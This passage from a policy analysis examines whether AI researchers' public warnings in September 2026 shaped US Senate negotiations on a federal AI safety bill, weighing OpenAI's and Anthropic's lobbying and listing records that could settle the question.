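OpenAI's support for the talks is a little surprising, because the draft would have let the government block some releases, a power that OpenAI's blueprint had ruled out for CAISI. Lehane had said that the company would back bills it would not have written itself, so OpenAI may have accepted this power to get a national law. It may also have expected the negotiators to weaken the power. If Democrats and safety groups were right that the talks would let the industry police itself, OpenAI had less to lose than it would have under the draft as written.

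Coordination with the other senators is much less plausible. Hawley and Blumenthal sent OpenAI hostile letters on the day it made its request. Sanders wanted to stop OpenAI's development work altogether, and he invited no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta to speak at his briefing. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted this with the Senate's AI forums in 2023, where technology executives told senators which rules they could accept.

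Anthropic was also lobbying, but for a different framework of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that the company told Politico in October it had been promoting this framework to federal and state lawmakers "since June". Gold and Wu listed Anthropic among the sceptics of the Senate talks in mid-September, and it opposed giving the Commerce Department a standing power to halt models. It is unclear when Anthropic began circulating the draft bill that Politico obtained.

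These positions count against the theory that Anthropic organised its researchers' warnings as lobbying. The warnings helped a bill that the company had doubts about, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was a good argument for the power it opposed. Anthropic could still have hoped that public alarm would lead Congress to adopt the company's own framework instead. But Coxon had just resigned, and no one has produced evidence that Anthropic's lobbyists knew in advance what he would write.

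### Three explanations

The push for federal rules began before the warnings, and nearly every major proposal was already public. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was almost a year old, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Warner, Lieu, Obernolte and Sanders had all made theirs public between June and 3 September. The idea of a special committee on AI was not new either, since Duball had reported in July that House Democrats wanted a bipartisan group on the subject. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, had described an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight" of frontier AI before the Hugging Face breach.

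The warnings more likely intensified a push already under way. Several lawmakers spoke up within days, including some who had no AI safety bill of their own, and Gold's phrase "jolted awake" came from reporting on Congress that week. The warnings also changed the topic of discussion. In July most of it was about agents breaking into computers, but by 14 September reporters were asking the Senate majority leader whether AI threatened humanity's existence. At least some of this probably affected what senators thought they had to do.

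The added attention may not have helped the bill, though. On the Senate's first day back, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, which he might not have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. He might have found it easier to accept a bill presented as a response to computer break-ins. The voluntary accord he signed at the end of the month suggests he did not oppose every safety measure.

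Another possibility is that the warnings mainly changed how journalists reported events that would have happened anyway. That explanation fits Hawley's investigation, the July timetable for the Cruz draft, and Business Standard's headline. It fits Kelly's appeal and Sanders's letter less well, since both men said they were responding to the researchers. Senators also read the news and hear from constituents who have read it, so the warnings could have put pressure on them through the coverage, even if the first reports exaggerated the warnings' effect.

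On the available evidence, rapid progress in AI and the summer's incidents did most to create the demand for rules, and the warnings intensified that demand and put more emphasis on extinction. It is less certain how much the warnings changed what senators did. They did not lead to a vote on any of the main proposals or to the Cruz draft being introduced before the election.

### Evidence that would settle the question

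Dated versions of the Cruz draft would be the most useful evidence. If the version from early September already contained the duty of care and the power to block releases, Coxon had little to do with its content. If, after 8 September, negotiators added either provision or added loss of control to the list of risks, the warnings probably mattered. Emails about the planned date of introduction would show whether the senators moved it.

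Similar records could resolve the question for Hawley and OpenAI. An August draft of Hawley's letter would show that the investigation came before the warnings. The editing history of Lehane's post would show whether OpenAI had chosen 9 September in advance. Emails between OpenAI and Cruz's staff could show whether they had agreed on what to say. Emails containing only comments on the draft would suggest ordinary lobbying.

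Outsiders will have trouble getting most of the records that would show how these events were connected. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress or private companies, though it does cover the Commerce Department, which may have drafts if senators asked its officials for advice. Companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. These reports list the issues and the chambers of Congress lobbied, but not the individual senators or the dates of meetings. A single report covers July to September, so it would not show which of OpenAI's lobbying came before Coxon resigned and which came after.

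Aides could describe the talks more fully, but their memories may favor their own party. A Republican aide may prefer to say that the bill was always about weapons, while a Democratic aide may want to credit the warnings and blame Republicans for ignoring them. Their accounts would be more convincing if aides from both parties gave the same dates, especially if calendars or emails supported them.
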